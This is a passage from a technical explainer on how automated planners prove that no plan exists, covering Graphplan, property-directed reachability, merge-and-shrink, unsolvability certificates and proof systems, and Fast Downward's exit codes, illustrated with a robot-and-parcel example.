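The planner builds a graph that alternates between facts that might be true at a given time and actions that might be possible then. It also records which pairs of facts and which pairs of actions exclude each other. Two actions exclude each other if one deletes something the other needs or produces, or if a precondition of one excludes a precondition of the other. Two facts exclude each other if every way of making one true excludes every way of making the other true. These rules miss some incompatible pairs, so the graph may allow some impossible combinations, but it never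 leaves out a valid plan of the length it covers.

For variant 2, with "the gripper is empty" as a separate fact, the graph grows as follows:

- **Time 1.** The robot and the parcel are in A, and the gripper is empty.
- **Time 2.** The robot might be in B, or the parcel might be in the gripper. These facts exclude each other, because the robot needs an empty gripper to enter B.
- **Time 3.** The robot might be in C. This also excludes the parcel being in the gripper, because the robot could only have come from B.
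- **Time 4.** Nothing new is possible. To drop the parcel in C, the robot would have to be there with the parcel in its gripper, and the graph excludes that pair.

Times 3 and 4 have the same facts and the same exclusions. Each level depends only on the one before, so all later levels will be the same. "The parcel is in C" never appears, so Graphplan can report, without searching for a plan, that none exists. The FF heuristic did not detect this dead end because it ignores everything that actions make false.

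Every graph eventually stops changing because it can only gain facts and compatible pairs of facts, and there are finitely many of both. Doing nothing preserves a fact, so facts never disappear from the graph, and two facts that are compatible at one time stay compatible.

Some unsolvable tasks pass this quick test. Blum and Furst give the example of three blocks, where A must be on B, B on C, and C on A. Any two of these goals can be achieved together, so checking pairs doesn't reveal that all three can't. For such tasks, Graphplan uses the failures it stores while searching backwards from the goals. Whenever it finds that a set of facts can't be achieved at a certain time, it stores that set.

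Suppose the graph has stopped changing at level n. Graphplan reports that no plan exists if it then completes a whole unsuccessful stage without storing a new set at level n. Blum and Furst's proof runs as follows:

1. Because the graph has stopped changing, the sets stored at level n + 1 after this stage are the same as those stored at level n after the previous stage.
2. The latest stage added nothing at level n, so both levels now hold the same collection of sets.
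3. Graphplan stored a set at level n + 1 only after tracing every way of achieving it back to some set at level n. Achieving any set in the collection therefore requires achieving another one a step earlier.
4. The initial state contains none of these sets, so no sequence of actions can ever achieve a first one.

Every plan would have to achieve one of the sets, so no plan exists. The number of stored sets never falls and has a maximum, so the test eventually succeeds on every unsolvable task. But that maximum is exponential in the size of the level, so the test may take a long time to succeed.

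The proof covers the algorithm, but a program that implements it can still contain errors. When Suda ran IPP, a mature planner based on Graphplan, it wrongly reported that most tasks in two competition domains were unsolvable. Each of the four other planners in his main comparison found plans for all 100 tasks in those domains.

### Property-directed reachability

Property-directed reachability (PDR) also stops by itself. Aaron Bradley invented it to verify hardware, and Suda adapted it to planning and showed that Graphplan is essentially a special case of it. Each SAT call in PDR covers a single step, whereas the formulas in planning as satisfiability grow with the plan length k.

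PDR maintains a sequence of layers L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on. Each layer is a formula that describes a set of states. Layer Lᵢ contains every state from which the goal is at most i steps away, and possibly others. The layers always satisfy three conditions:

1. L₀ contains exactly the goal states.
2. Each layer contains all the states of the layer before it.
3. If an action leads from a state s into Lᵢ, then s is in Lᵢ₊₁.

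At first, every layer except L₀ contains all states, and PDR gradually removes those that are too far from the goal. Suppose PDR checks whether the initial state of variant 2 is one step from the goal. No action can put the parcel on the floor of C, because the parcel is neither in C already nor in the gripper. This holds wherever the robot is, so PDR removes every state with these two properties from L₁ at once.

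Once Lₖ no longer contains the initial state, no plan of k steps or fewer exists. PDR then checks whether two neighbouring layers up to Lₖ, Lⱼ and Lⱼ₊₁, are equal. If so, no plan of any length exists. To see why, suppose there were a plan. Its last state is a goal state, so it is in Lⱼ. By condition 3, the state before it is in Lⱼ₊₁, which equals Lⱼ. Repeating this argument back to the start of the plan puts the initial state in Lⱼ, but PDR has already removed it from that layer.

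This happens almost immediately on variant 2 if we consider only the eight permitted states. L₀ consists of the three states with the parcel on the floor of C. L₁ adds the state where the robot holds the parcel in C. The robot can reach that state only by picking up the parcel in C, which starts from a state in L₀, or by carrying it in from B, which the constraint forbids. L₂ therefore equals L₁. The other four permitted states form an inductive set that contains the initial state, and a planner can turn such a set into a certificate.

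Suda tested PDR on 183 unsolvable tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. His best configuration proved 94 of them unsolvable. In an earlier study, exhaustive search without a heuristic proved 66, and search with merge-and-shrink, a heuristic based on a simplified state space, proved 119. The earlier study used slower computers with less memory, so its methods might have done better on Suda's machines.

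PDR did worst on sliding-tile puzzles, where it solved none of 20 tasks and exhaustive search solved 10. Half of all tile arrangements are unreachable from any given start, and a short parity argument shows which half. PDR's formulas can't express that argument compactly. Suda let PDR run to the end on one eight-tile puzzle, which took about a day. The final layer needed 181,440 separate conditions, half the number of possible arrangements.

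A feature that helps a planner prove that no plan exists may not help it find plans. One optional part of PDR tries to carry conditions forward from each layer to the next, which makes neighbouring layers coincide sooner. Switching it off cut the number of unsolvability proofs from 94 to 61. On Suda's main benchmarks, where over 99% of the tasks have plans, the same feature slightly slowed his planner at a three-minute limit. Developers who test only on solvable tasks could easily decide to leave it out.

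### Papers that build the limit into "unsolvable"

Some researchers make the length limit part of the task. Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, study hybrid planning, which combines discrete actions with continuous change such as a draining battery. They define a planning problem as a domain, an initial state and a goal state, and a number called Depth. A valid plan has at most Depth actions, and a problem is unsolvable if it has no valid plan. By this definition, variant 3 with a Depth of 4 is unsolvable, although the robot could deliver the parcel in five actions.

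The definition is consistent, and a limit can make sense in languages where it is undecidable whether a plan of any length exists. But a reader who knows only the usual meaning could mistake a result about short plans for a result about all plans. The explanations that Sarwar and Ray's method produces can be misread in the same way. The method identifies waypoints that every valid plan must pass through, and reports the earliest one that the agent can't reach. In their main example, a rover has to collect samples with a battery charge of 10 units, and the method reports a grid cell as out of reach. The battery only drains, so allowing more actions wouldn't help. In another task, a waypoint might be out of reach only because Depth is too small, and the explanation would look the same.

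A user can check for longer plans by raising the limit. If the search still finds none, the result covers only plans up to the new limit, unless that limit is a completeness threshold.

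## Proofs of unsolvability and how they are checked

A planner can also prove a task unsolvable by showing that an easier version of it, called a relaxation, has no plan. Every plan for the real task also works in the relaxation, so the real task has no plan either. The proof covers plans of every length and may not require searching the real task's states.

A relaxation may have plans that fail on the real task, so finding one does not show whether the real task is solvable. A planner that relies on a relaxation is correct when it reports that a task is unsolvable, but it may miss some unsolvable tasks.

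### Ignoring delete effects

The relaxation behind the FF heuristic ignores everything that actions make false, so facts only accumulate. Suppose the doorway between B and C is bricked up in variant 1 of the parcel task. In the relaxed task, the robot can be in A or B, and the parcel can be on the floor of either room or in the gripper, but after that no action adds anything new. "The parcel is in C" is never added, so no plan exists. This check takes time proportional to the size of the task description.

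This relaxation fails to show that variant 2, where the parcel may never enter B, is unsolvable, because the fact "the gripper is empty" stays true after the robot picks up the parcel. It would succeed if the same building were described with a separate fact for holding the parcel in each room and a separate action for carrying it through each doorway. The safety constraint would then remove the actions that carry the parcel into B, so the robot could never hold the parcel in C, even if no fact ever became false.

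Switching to another heuristic of the same family doesn't help. Hoffmann, Kissmann and Torralba (2014) point out in *“Distance”? Who Cares?* that heuristics based on relaxed plans recognise no more dead ends than hᵐᵃˣ, an older and simpler heuristic. That heuristic ignores delete effects and estimates the cost of reaching the most expensive goal fact.

### Grouping states together

An abstraction, another kind of relaxation, treats groups of states as single nodes. The smaller graph has an arrow from group X to group Y if some action leads from a state in X to a state in Y. Every plan corresponds to a path in this graph, so if no path leads from the initial state's group to a group with a goal state, the task is unsolvable.

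Merge-and-shrink is a method for building such groups one variable at a time:

1. Draw the graph for a single variable, such as the robot's position.
2. Shrink the graph by combining some of its nodes.
3. Merge in another variable by forming all combinations of the nodes and the new variable's values.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the graph includes every variable.

Planners had used merge-and-shrink to estimate distances, so the shrinking step had to avoid distorting those distances. Hoffmann and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their heuristic returns infinity for a state it recognises as a dead end and 0 for any other, so the planner can combine many more nodes without losing information.

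In variant 3, for example, the robot can drive between A, D, E and C in both directions, with or without the parcel. If it can complete the delivery from one of these rooms, it can do so from the others, so the planner can combine the four rooms into one node. The five-step plan then shrinks to two steps, picking up the parcel and dropping it. Two steps would be a poor estimate of the distance, but the planner still gets the correct answer about whether a plan exists. In variant 2, every drive starts or ends in B, and the robot can enter B only with an empty gripper. The planner therefore can't combine any rooms this way, and the obstacle stays in the graph.

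More generally, the rule applies to actions that involve only variables already in the graph. Nothing in the rest of the task can block these actions, so if two nodes can reach each other through them, either both can lead to the goal or neither can. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that combining such nodes never hides a dead end.

If the graph is still too large, the planner has to combine nodes that differ in ways that matter. Combining all three rooms in variant 2 would make the delivery look possible, because in the combined graph the robot could pick up the parcel and drop it in C without entering B. The planner would fail to detect that the task is unsolvable, but it couldn't report a solvable task as unsolvable.

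### Checking a few variables at a time

*Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* uses a simpler abstraction, which keeps a few variables and deletes all others from the initial state, the goal and the actions. The program checks the reduced task for each variable alone, then for each pair, and so on up to sets of k variables. If any of these reduced tasks has no plan, neither does the full task.

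In one test task, several agents have to cross a grid divided by a wall with a one-tile gap. A tile becomes impassable after an agent visits it, so only one agent can get through. The program detects this from three variables, and the other agents and tiles don't matter.

The number of sets grows quickly with k. Another grid task has 70 variables, which form 54,740 sets of three and 916,895 sets of four. The program can skip sets without a goal variable, because deleting all the goals leaves nothing to achieve. It can also skip sets that split into unrelated parts, because it checks those parts separately. This leaves 4,624 sets of three and 102,510 sets of four.

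The researchers compared the program with several planners on six unsolvable tasks. It detected that all six were unsolvable, taking from 15 milliseconds to almost five minutes per task. FF detected none within 30 minutes. Two configurations of Fast Downward, the related planner LAMA, and a search without a heuristic each detected only one task, the same one. The researchers had modified or designed the tasks themselves, and they describe the set as small and probably biased.

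They also give an example that defeats the method. A ring of n lamps starts with every lamp off, and each action switches on a lamp if the previous lamp is on. The goal is to have one particular lamp on. No plan exists, because no lamp can be the first to light up. But if the program deletes even one lamp from the task, the action for the next lamp loses its precondition. That lamp can then be switched on, and the others after it, until the goal is reached. The program therefore detects that no plan exists only when it considers all n variables together, which is as hard as solving the original task.

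Extra knowledge about the task can make small sets more informative. A mutex group is a set of facts of which at most one can be true in any reachable state, such as the possible positions of a block. In a Blocksworld task whose goal puts A on B and B on A, the program needed sets of six variables, but sets of three were enough when it also rejected states that violated a mutex group. It then detected that a task with 64 blocks was unsolvable in about five minutes, while the best other method handled at most 16 blocks.

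### Results on a larger set of tasks

Hoffmann and colleagues tested many methods on 183 unsolvable tasks from eight domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. Suda compared property-directed reachability with the results of these experiments.

| Method | Tasks proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| Consistency checks on small sets of variables | 39 |
| Search without a heuristic | 66 |
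| Symbolic search, which stores whole sets of states as decision diagrams | 73 |
| Search with hᵐᵃˣ | 78 |
| Merge-and-shrink, best earlier version | 98 |
| Merge-and-shrink, new version | 111 |
| The new version after a check on pairs of facts | 119 |

Of these, the program that had detected all six tasks in its own test proved only 39 unsolvable, which supports its developers' caution about their examples.

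Part of the gain from merge-and-shrink came from a better order for merging the variables. The rule for combining nodes raised the number of tasks proved unsolvable from 101 to 111, and all ten additional tasks were sliding-tile puzzles. A stronger version of the rule can produce exponentially smaller graphs in theory, but it took so long to compute that the planner proved only 49 tasks unsolvable.

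No method was best in every domain. In a domain much like the grid with a gap in the wall, hᵐᵃˣ proved 21 of 25 tasks unsolvable, while the new version of merge-and-shrink proved five. A combination of hᵐᵃˣ and a coarser merge-and-shrink heuristic also proved 119 tasks unsolvable in total.

### Why an unsolvability claim needs a certificate

Anyone can check a plan by replaying it in the model, and programs such as VAL do so routinely. If the plan works, errors in the planner that produced it don't matter. A planner that prints only "unsolvable" gives the user nothing to replay, so the user has to trust the algorithm, its implementation and the computer that ran it. Fast Downward's landmark heuristic and the planner IPP both reported solvable tasks as unsolvable, so this trust can be misplaced even with mature software.

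The organisers of a 2016 competition for proving unsolvability faced the same problem. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) reports that a planner was disqualified from a whole domain if it wrongly called one of its tasks unsolvable. The rule discouraged guessing, but it works only when the organisers already know whether the task is solvable.

*Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) considers several ways to gain more confidence in a planner's answers. One could prove an entire planner correct with a theorem prover, but modern planners are usually too complex for that. Developers normally prove the algorithm correct on paper and test the program on tasks with known answers, but these checks can still miss an error in the code. Eriksson prefers certifying algorithms, which produce a certificate with every answer. If the certificate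 checker works correctly, a valid certificate shows that the particular answer is right, though not that the planner is always right.

SAT solvers must already support certificates of unsatisfiability to take part in the SAT competitions, according to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*.

### Inductive certificates

The certificate that Eriksson, Röger and Helmert proposed in 2017 is a set of states S that meets three conditions:

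1. S contains the initial state.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

By condition 3, S is an inductive set, which means that no action leads out of it. A plan would have to start in S and end at a goal state outside it, so no plan exists. Conversely, every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states meets the conditions.

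For variant 2, S can be the set of states described by this formula:

*The parcel is on the floor of A, or the robot is in A holding it.*

The formula covers the four states that an exhaustive search of variant 2 can reach, including the initial state. In every goal state the parcel is on the floor of C, so no goal state satisfies the formula. A checker goes through the ten actions to verify condition 3.

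| Action | Where in S it is applicable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four moves | parcel on the floor of A | parcel still on the floor of A |
| Pick up in A | robot in A, parcel on the floor of A | robot in A holding the parcel |
| Drop in A | robot in A holding the parcel | parcel on the floor of A |
| Pick up in B or C | nowhere | – |
| Drop in B or C | nowhere | – |

Only the move from A to B could take the parcel out of A, and it requires an empty gripper. All three conditions hold, so variant 2 is unsolvable.

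#### States that can never occur

This check assumes that the robot and the parcel are each in one place. A checker that treats every fact as independently true or false must also test combinations that never occur, such as the parcel being in both A and C. That combination satisfies the formula and the goal, so the checker would reject the certificate.

The planner can repair the formula by adding three requirements: the robot is in exactly one room, the parcel is in exactly one place, and the gripper is empty exactly when it does not hold the parcel. The initial state meets these requirements and every action preserves them, so the extended formula passes all three tests.

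Planners often use mutex groups without stating them, but a certificate has to make them explicit. Eriksson and colleagues discuss Trapper, an algorithm that finds sets of states that no action can leave. Such a set may contain goal states that the search could never reach because they violate a mutex. The set becomes a valid certificate only when the planner adds the mutexes and the checker confirms that actions preserve them.

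#### Formulas that are quick to check

A certificate that listed every reachable state would often be far too long, so planners use formulas. With arbitrary formulas, however, the tests can be very hard. Eriksson and colleagues therefore use three restricted formats:

- **Binary decision diagrams (BDDs)** work like flow charts that ask about one fact at a time, with identical parts stored only once.
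- **Horn formulas** consist of clauses that contain at most one positive fact.
- **2-CNF formulas** consist of clauses that contain at most two facts or negated facts.

For each action, the checker uses two copies of every fact, one for the state before the action and one for the state after. It encodes that the first state satisfies the formula and that the action turns the first state into the second, then tests whether the second state must satisfy the formula too. In all three formats, this takes at most polynomial time in the size of the task and the certificate, but the certificate may have to be exponentially long in the worst case, unless NP = PSPACE.

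Relaxations often provide short certificates. In variant 1, where the doorway between B and C is bricked up, only the facts "the robot is in C" and "the parcel is in C" remain unreachable when delete effects are ignored. The certificate describes the set of states in which both are false. This set includes every combination of the other facts, although only six states are reachable. A certificate's set may be much larger than the set of reachable states and still be much easier to describe.

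For merge-and-shrink, the certificate is the set of states to which the heuristic assigns infinity. A planner that merges one variable at a time, as in the steps above, can convert this set into a BDD in linear time.

#### Certificates from a heuristic search

A search that discards dead ends doesn't visit every reachable state, so the states it expands may not form an inductive set. For each dead end the heuristic recognised, the planner can add an inductive set that contains the dead end and no goal states, which completes the set.

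Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, illustrate this with a Sokoban puzzle. A box stands in the middle row, and the worker can push it only up or down. Either push puts it against a wall, and it can never be moved away from that wall. If the heuristic recognises both situations as dead ends, the search expands only the states in which the box hasn't moved. The certificate lists these states one by one and adds two sets, "the box is at the upper wall" and "the box is at the lower wall". Every action in an expanded state leads to another expanded state or into one of the two sets.

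### A proof system for dead states

If one of these certificates is invalid, it can be hard to find out why. All parts of a certificate must also use the same format, but merge-and-shrink naturally produces BDDs, while h², a heuristic that considers pairs of facts, produces Horn or 2-CNF formulas. A search that used both heuristics therefore could not produce a certificate.

In *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) solve these problems by building the proof in small steps. They call a state dead if no plan passes through it. Dead states include all dead ends, as well as states from which the goal can be reached but which cannot be reached from the initial state.

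The proof maintains a knowledge base of statements about sets of states, such as "S is dead" or "every state in S is also in T". These statements can enter the knowledge base in two ways. The checker tests *basic statements* directly against the task, for example that no action leads out of S. *Derivation rules* then produce new statements from those already in the knowledge base. There are eleven rules, including these:

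- The empty set is dead.
- If two sets are dead, so is their union.
- Every subset of a dead set is dead.
- If actions lead from S only to states in S or in a dead set, and the goal states in S are dead, then S is dead.
- If the initial state is dead, the task is unsolvable.
- If all goal states are dead, the task is unsolvable.

For variant 2, let S be the four states from the certificate. The proof runs as follows:

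1. Basic statements: S contains the initial state, S contains no goal state, and no action leads out of S.
2. The empty set is dead.
3. S contains no goal state, so the set of goal states in S is empty and therefore dead.
4. No action leads out of S and the goal states in S are dead, so S is dead.
5. The initial state is in S, so it is dead.
6. The task is unsolvable.

Only step 1 requires the checker to look at the robot's actions. In the other steps, it just confirms that each rule's premises are already in the knowledge base in exactly the required form. If a proof is invalid, the checker can identify the step that fails.

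A proof can also work backwards from the goal. Let T consist of the three goal states of variant 2 and the state where the robot holds the parcel in C. No action leads into T from outside, and the initial state is not in T, so no plan can enter T. Every state in T, including every goal state, is therefore dead, so the task is unsolvable.

#### Combining several heuristics

A heuristic search can now combine results from any number of heuristics in one proof. Let E be the set of expanded states and D the set of discarded ones. The planner proves each state in D dead, in the format that suits the heuristic that rejected it, and combines these results to show that D is dead. If E contains no goal state and all actions from E lead to states in E or D, the rules imply that E is dead too. E contains the initial state, so no plan exists.

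This replaces the assumption that a heuristic is safe with a proof for each state it discards. With the outdated distance table, for example, the planner could not have validly proved that the state with the robot at location D holding the parcel is dead, because a plan for variant 3 passes through it. A search limited to helpful actions would also fail the check, because it ignores some successors of the states in E, so the statement that all actions from those states lead to a state in E or D could be false.

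### How many proofs planners produced

To test their 2017 certificates, Eriksson and colleagues modified Fast Downward to produce them and ran it on 702 tasks with A*, a search method that finds an optimal plan if one exists. The planner had 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task, and the checker had four hours. With the hᵐᵃˣ heuristic, the unmodified planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable, the modified planner produced certificates for 136 of them, and the checker verified 123. With the merge-and-shrink heuristic, the figures were 223, 191 and 155.

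The failures came from the time and memory limits, and every certificate that the checker finished checking was valid. A user would therefore have received a verified answer for 58% of the tasks that the planner could prove unsolvable with hᵐᵃˣ, and for 70% of those it could prove unsolvable with merge-and-shrink.

The 2018 proof system did better. On almost the same set of tasks, Eriksson and colleagues obtained these results:

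| Planner | Proved unsolvable without writing a proof | Wrote a proof | Proof verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* with hᵐᵃˣ | 211 | 168 | 167 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink | 230 | 191 | 184 |
| A* with h² | 183 | 177 | 177 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink and h² | 204 | 199 | 195 |
| Clause learning | 385 | 386 | 383 |

Steinmetz and Hoffmann's clause-learning planner improves its heuristic whenever it reaches a dead end that the heuristic didn't recognise. The researchers ran it until the heuristic recognised the initial state as a dead end, so the proof didn't have to list expanded states. The planner proved the most tasks unsolvable, and the checker verified over 99% of its results.

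With hᵐᵃˣ, writing a proof was about ten times faster than producing an inductive certificate on the harder tasks. With merge-and-shrink, the times were similar but the proofs were often much smaller. In the most extreme case, the proof was 60 KB and the corresponding certificate was 19.2 GB.

At first, the checker rejected proofs from the clause-learning planner in two domains. The researchers found that the planner's code computed a stronger version of the heuristic described in the published paper, one that also used mutexes. Once they added the mutexes to the proofs, the checker accepted them. The planner's answers had been correct, but the published argument did not justify them. Users given only the answer "unsolvable" would have had no reason to look for the discrepancy.

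#### Property-directed reachability

In 2020, Eriksson and Helmert extended this work to property-directed reachability (PDR), which stops when two neighbouring layers are equal. For variant 2, the final layer is the set T from the backward proof above, so the planner's result already contains the main part of a proof.

In general, though, PDR describes its layers with clauses of any length, which the restricted formats can't always represent. Checking such a layer may require a SAT solver, whose answer then needs its own certificate.

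### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

When a planner reports that a plan is optimal, it also implies that a plan with a lower cost is impossible. Replaying the plan confirms that it works and shows its cost, but doesn't prove that it is optimal.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) introduces certificates for such claims. They resemble inductive certificates, but consist of pairs of a state and the cost spent to reach it. To prove that no plan is cheaper than some bound B, a planner needs a set of pairs that meets three conditions:

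1. The set contains the initial state with cost 0.
2. If it contains a state with some cost, it also contains every state that one action leads to, with that action's cost added, as long as the total stays below B.
3. It contains no goal state with a cost below B.

The five-step plan for variant 3 is an example with B = 5. Each state's number is the count of doorways on the parcel's shortest permitted route to C, plus two if the parcel is on the floor outside C, or plus one if it is in the gripper. The set contains every pair where this number plus the steps taken so far is at least 5.

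The initial state has the number 3 + 2 = 5, so it is in the set with 0 steps taken. Each action adds one step and lowers the number by at most one, so the number plus the steps taken never falls below 5. In a goal state the number is 0, so the robot must have taken at least five steps, and the plan is therefore optimal.

The certificate expresses this argument in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. These constraints make it easy to reason about costs. A proof may divide 2x + 2y ≥ 1 by two and round up the right-hand side to get x + y ≥ 1, so at least one of the two variables must be 1. An existing program, VeriPB, can check proofs of this kind.

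An earlier approach encoded the search for a lower-cost plan as an ordinary planning task and certified that task as unsolvable, but the encoding could make the task exponentially larger. With the new method, A* writes most of the proof while it searches. Because the cost of the best plan isn't known until the end, A* uses placeholders for the bound and defines them afterwards. The researchers show that this slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that the heuristic can also produce proofs of its estimates with constant overhead. They detail how to do this for hᵐᵃˣ and for pattern databases, which store distances from an abstraction that keeps only some of the variables. They expect the method to cover many other planning algorithms but have not proved it.

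### Verified checking for temporal planning

In temporal planning, actions take time and can overlap. The algorithms are so complex that it is hard to make an existing planner produce certificates. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), David Wang and Mohammad Abdulaziz instead translate the task into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. A model checker then searches for a run of the network that reaches the goal. If there is none, it produces a certificate for a separate checker to verify.

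Each action becomes one automaton, with clocks that measure the time since the action last started and ended. Another automaton sets up the initial state and tests whether the goal holds and all actions have finished.

The certificate is about the automata, so it is useful only if the translation is correct. Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, that every plan for the task corresponds to a run of the network. So if no run of the network reaches the goal, the task has no plan. As with any relaxation, this conclusion would hold even if the network also had runs that match no plan. The certificate checker, which Wimmer and von Mutius had developed earlier, is also verified in Isabelle/HOL.

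The details of the translation affect which plans a certificate rules out. Earlier translations allowed only one action at a time to start or end, with a short gap before the next. A certificate for such a network would not rule out a plan in which two robots have to set off at the same moment. The new translation allows simultaneous starts and ends when the actions don't interfere. It still doesn't allow an action to overlap with another copy of itself, a restriction that keeps temporal planning decidable.

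### What the user still has to trust

With a certificate, the user has to trust the checker instead of the planner. This is an improvement because a checker is usually much smaller and can work with many planners. But a checker can also contain errors, and it may share some with the planner. In the 2017 experiments, for example, the modified Fast Downward and the checker used the same BDD library, so an error in it could have affected both. If a theorem prover has verified the checker, as in Wang and Abdulaziz's approach, the user mainly has to trust the theorem prover's small core.

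Translation from PDDL can also introduce errors. The certificates for classical planning refer to a list of concrete facts and actions, which a program generates from the general rules the user writes in PDDL. If that program omitted the doorway between A and D, variant 3 would become almost the same task as variant 2. The planner could prove the resulting task unsolvable, and a checker that received the same list would accept the proof. Using a separately written translator for the checker would reduce this risk. For temporal planning, Wang and Abdulaziz have also not fully verified the connection to PDDL. They expect their definition of a plan to match the one in an existing verified plan validator for the PDDL features they support, but they have not yet proved this formally.

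Finally, the user has to trust the model, because even a perfect translator and a verified checker can't detect a doorway that the modeller left out of the PDDL file.

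## What planning software reports when it stops

Without a certificate, a user has to rely on the planner's printed output and its exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Scripts often read only the exit code. By convention, 0 means success, and the planner's developers choose what the other numbers mean. The public issue tracker for Fast Downward, a widely used planner, records how its developers chose their codes.

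### Separate codes for separate failures

In 2012 Fast Downward returned a non-zero exit code both when it had exhausted its search and when something had gone wrong. In *Revise exit status from search*, the user rpgoldman (2012) complained that a script could tell the two cases apart only by looking for certain phrases in the output, which would stop working as soon as the wording changed. The user also mentioned that a search that is complete in the program's sense may not be complete in the logical sense.

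Malte Helmert's first proposal had three failure codes: no plan found, wrong usage, and everything else. Running out of memory was a further problem because the planner did not detect failed memory requests, and the operating system determined the exit code.

A year later the developers settled on a more detailed list of codes, which they merged in May 2013. One code meant "provably unsolvable", and another meant that an incomplete algorithm had reported no solution. Others covered running out of memory, running out of time, and a mixture of both.

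In *Driver*, a discussion of the script that runs the planner's components, silvan (2017) asked why a timeout should count as a failure when the user had set the limit. He suggested returning 0 whenever nothing had gone seriously wrong. Helmert objected that users would then get the same code whether the planner found a plan, exhausted the search, timed out or ran out of memory. He compared the planner with grep, a text-search program that returns a non-zero code when it finds no match, even though no error has occurred.

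Helmert's view prevailed, and in 2018 the developers merged a regrouped list of exit codes. In Fast Downward's *Exit Codes*, codes 0 to 3 mean that the planner succeeded, 10 to 12 that it ended without an error or a plan, 20 to 24 that it ran out of time or memory, and 30 to 37 that it met an error or an unsupported feature. Code 11 means that the task is provably unsolvable within the current cost bound, and code 12 that the search ended without finding a solution.

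### Why exhausted searches kept the cautious code

For years Fast Downward hardly used code 11. According to the documentation, only hill-climbing returned it. Hill-climbing is one of the planner's incomplete methods, but it can still show that a task is unsolvable in some cases, for example when a safe heuristic gives the initial state an infinite value. Every other search that ran out of states returned code 12, including plain forward searches that had proved the task unsolvable.

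The program could not tell these searches apart because it did not track whether the user's combination of search method, heuristic and options was complete. Two days before the developers merged the 2013 codes, jendrik (2013) proposed in *Add more information about heuristics and searches to the code* that each search method and heuristic should declare properties such as safety. The planner could then return the "unsolvable" code wherever it was justified. In March 2021 he closed the issue because nobody planned to work on it.

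On the parcel task, two searches ended with code 12 and the line "Completely explored state space -- no solution!" One was a forward search that discards nothing. It proved variant 2 unsolvable, so the code understated the result. The other was restricted to preferred operators, Fast Downward's version of helpful actions. Such a search may miss the plan for variant 3, and here it did, so the message was false.

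Code 10 was reserved for tasks that the translator, which turns PDDL into the form that the search uses, found to be unsolvable. But the translator never returned this code. Instead, it wrote a small dummy task with no plan and passed that to the search. Helmert explained this as a leftover from the days of more primitive scripts. As a result, even when the translator had proved a task unsolvable before the search began, the planner returned code 12 unless the user had chosen hill-climbing.

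### The completeness checks of 2026

In February 2026 the developers returned to the problem. Their aim, stated in *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness* (gabi, 2026), was for the planner to report unsolvability in more of the cases where it finds no plan. Before it interprets an empty open list (the list of states still to expand), the planner now checks its configuration: whether the search algorithm is complete, whether the pruning method preserves completeness, whether the heuristics are safe, and how the open list treats a state that one of several heuristics rejects.

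The developers tested this on a small Blocksworld task that they had made unsolvable in a way the translator would not notice. The expected codes for some of their configurations show how the rule works:

| Configuration | Expected code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A* without heuristic information | 11 | It discards no state as a dead end |
| A* with LM-cut, a safe heuristic | 11 | It discards only real dead ends |
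| Best-first search that alternates between a safe and an unsafe heuristic | 11 | The safe heuristic's list keeps any state that could lead to a plan |
| The same with two unsafe heuristics | 12 | Both may reject a state on every plan |
| Best-first search with preferred operators only | 12 | It may leave out an action that every plan needs |
| Enforced hill-climbing | 12 | It may commit itself to a dead end |

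The check depends only on the configuration, not the task, which makes it quick but conservative. If a search with preferred operators happens to try every useful action on a particular task, its failure proves that no plan exists, but the planner still returns code 12.

#### A code for bounded searches

A complete search can also fail because the user set a cost bound. The old definition of code 11 covered both this case and full unsolvability. The new version has a separate code, 13, for a task that is unsolvable within the bound.

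Fast Downward accepts only plans whose total cost is below the bound. If each action costs 1 and the bound is 5, a complete search of variant 3 misses the five-step plan and ends with code 13. If the user raises the bound to 6, the search finds the plan.

#### New messages

The printed line needed correcting too. One of the developers, Claudia, wrote in the same discussion that it was wrong for incomplete configurations, since the search might not have explored the whole state space. With a bound, she added, it could mislead even when the configuration was complete within that bound. She considered deleting the line but preferred to keep the information in some form. Another developer, simon, then proposed a different message for each case:

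- For a complete search without a bound: "Search terminated -- no solution exists."
- For a complete search with a bound, here 42: "Search terminated -- no solution for cost bound 42 exists."
- For an incomplete search: "Search terminated without finding a solution."

The second message means that no plan costs 41 or less. A plan that costs exactly 42 may still exist, but a user who doesn't know that the bound is exclusive could easily miss this. The wording here is from the February proposals and may differ in the merged version.

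#### After the merge

The developers had merged the new checks by 28 July 2026, with two follow-ups still open. One concerns iterated search, which runs several search algorithms one after another in a single run. Its completeness check always returns "not complete" for now and prints a warning that the real check is missing (simon, 2026, *Remove continue_on_fail option in iterated search*). A user can therefore run a complete algorithm as part of an iterated search, exhaust its search space, and still get code 12.

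To fix this, iterated search would need information about its component algorithms that it can't yet access when it needs it. The developers want to change how components fit together before they write the check, and Fast Downward's *List of issues* still listed that work as in progress in early October 2026. The developers also want iterated search to stop as soon as a complete algorithm has found no solution, because running the remaining algorithms would be pointless.

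The other follow-up concerns bounds that don't affect the search. Any bounded search that is complete within its bound now returns code 13 if it fails, even if the bound never caused it to reject anything. In *report unsolvability for bounded search algos if the bound was not used*, simon (2026) calls this correct but less informative than it could be, and proposes treating an unused bound as infinite.

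With a bound of 5, variants 2 and 3 both currently produce code 13. Under the proposed change, variant 2 would produce code 11 instead, because the search never tries a sequence of actions that costs more than 3, so the bound has no effect and the failure rules out plans of any length. Variant 3 would still produce code 13, because the bound stops the search just before the robot drops the parcel in C.

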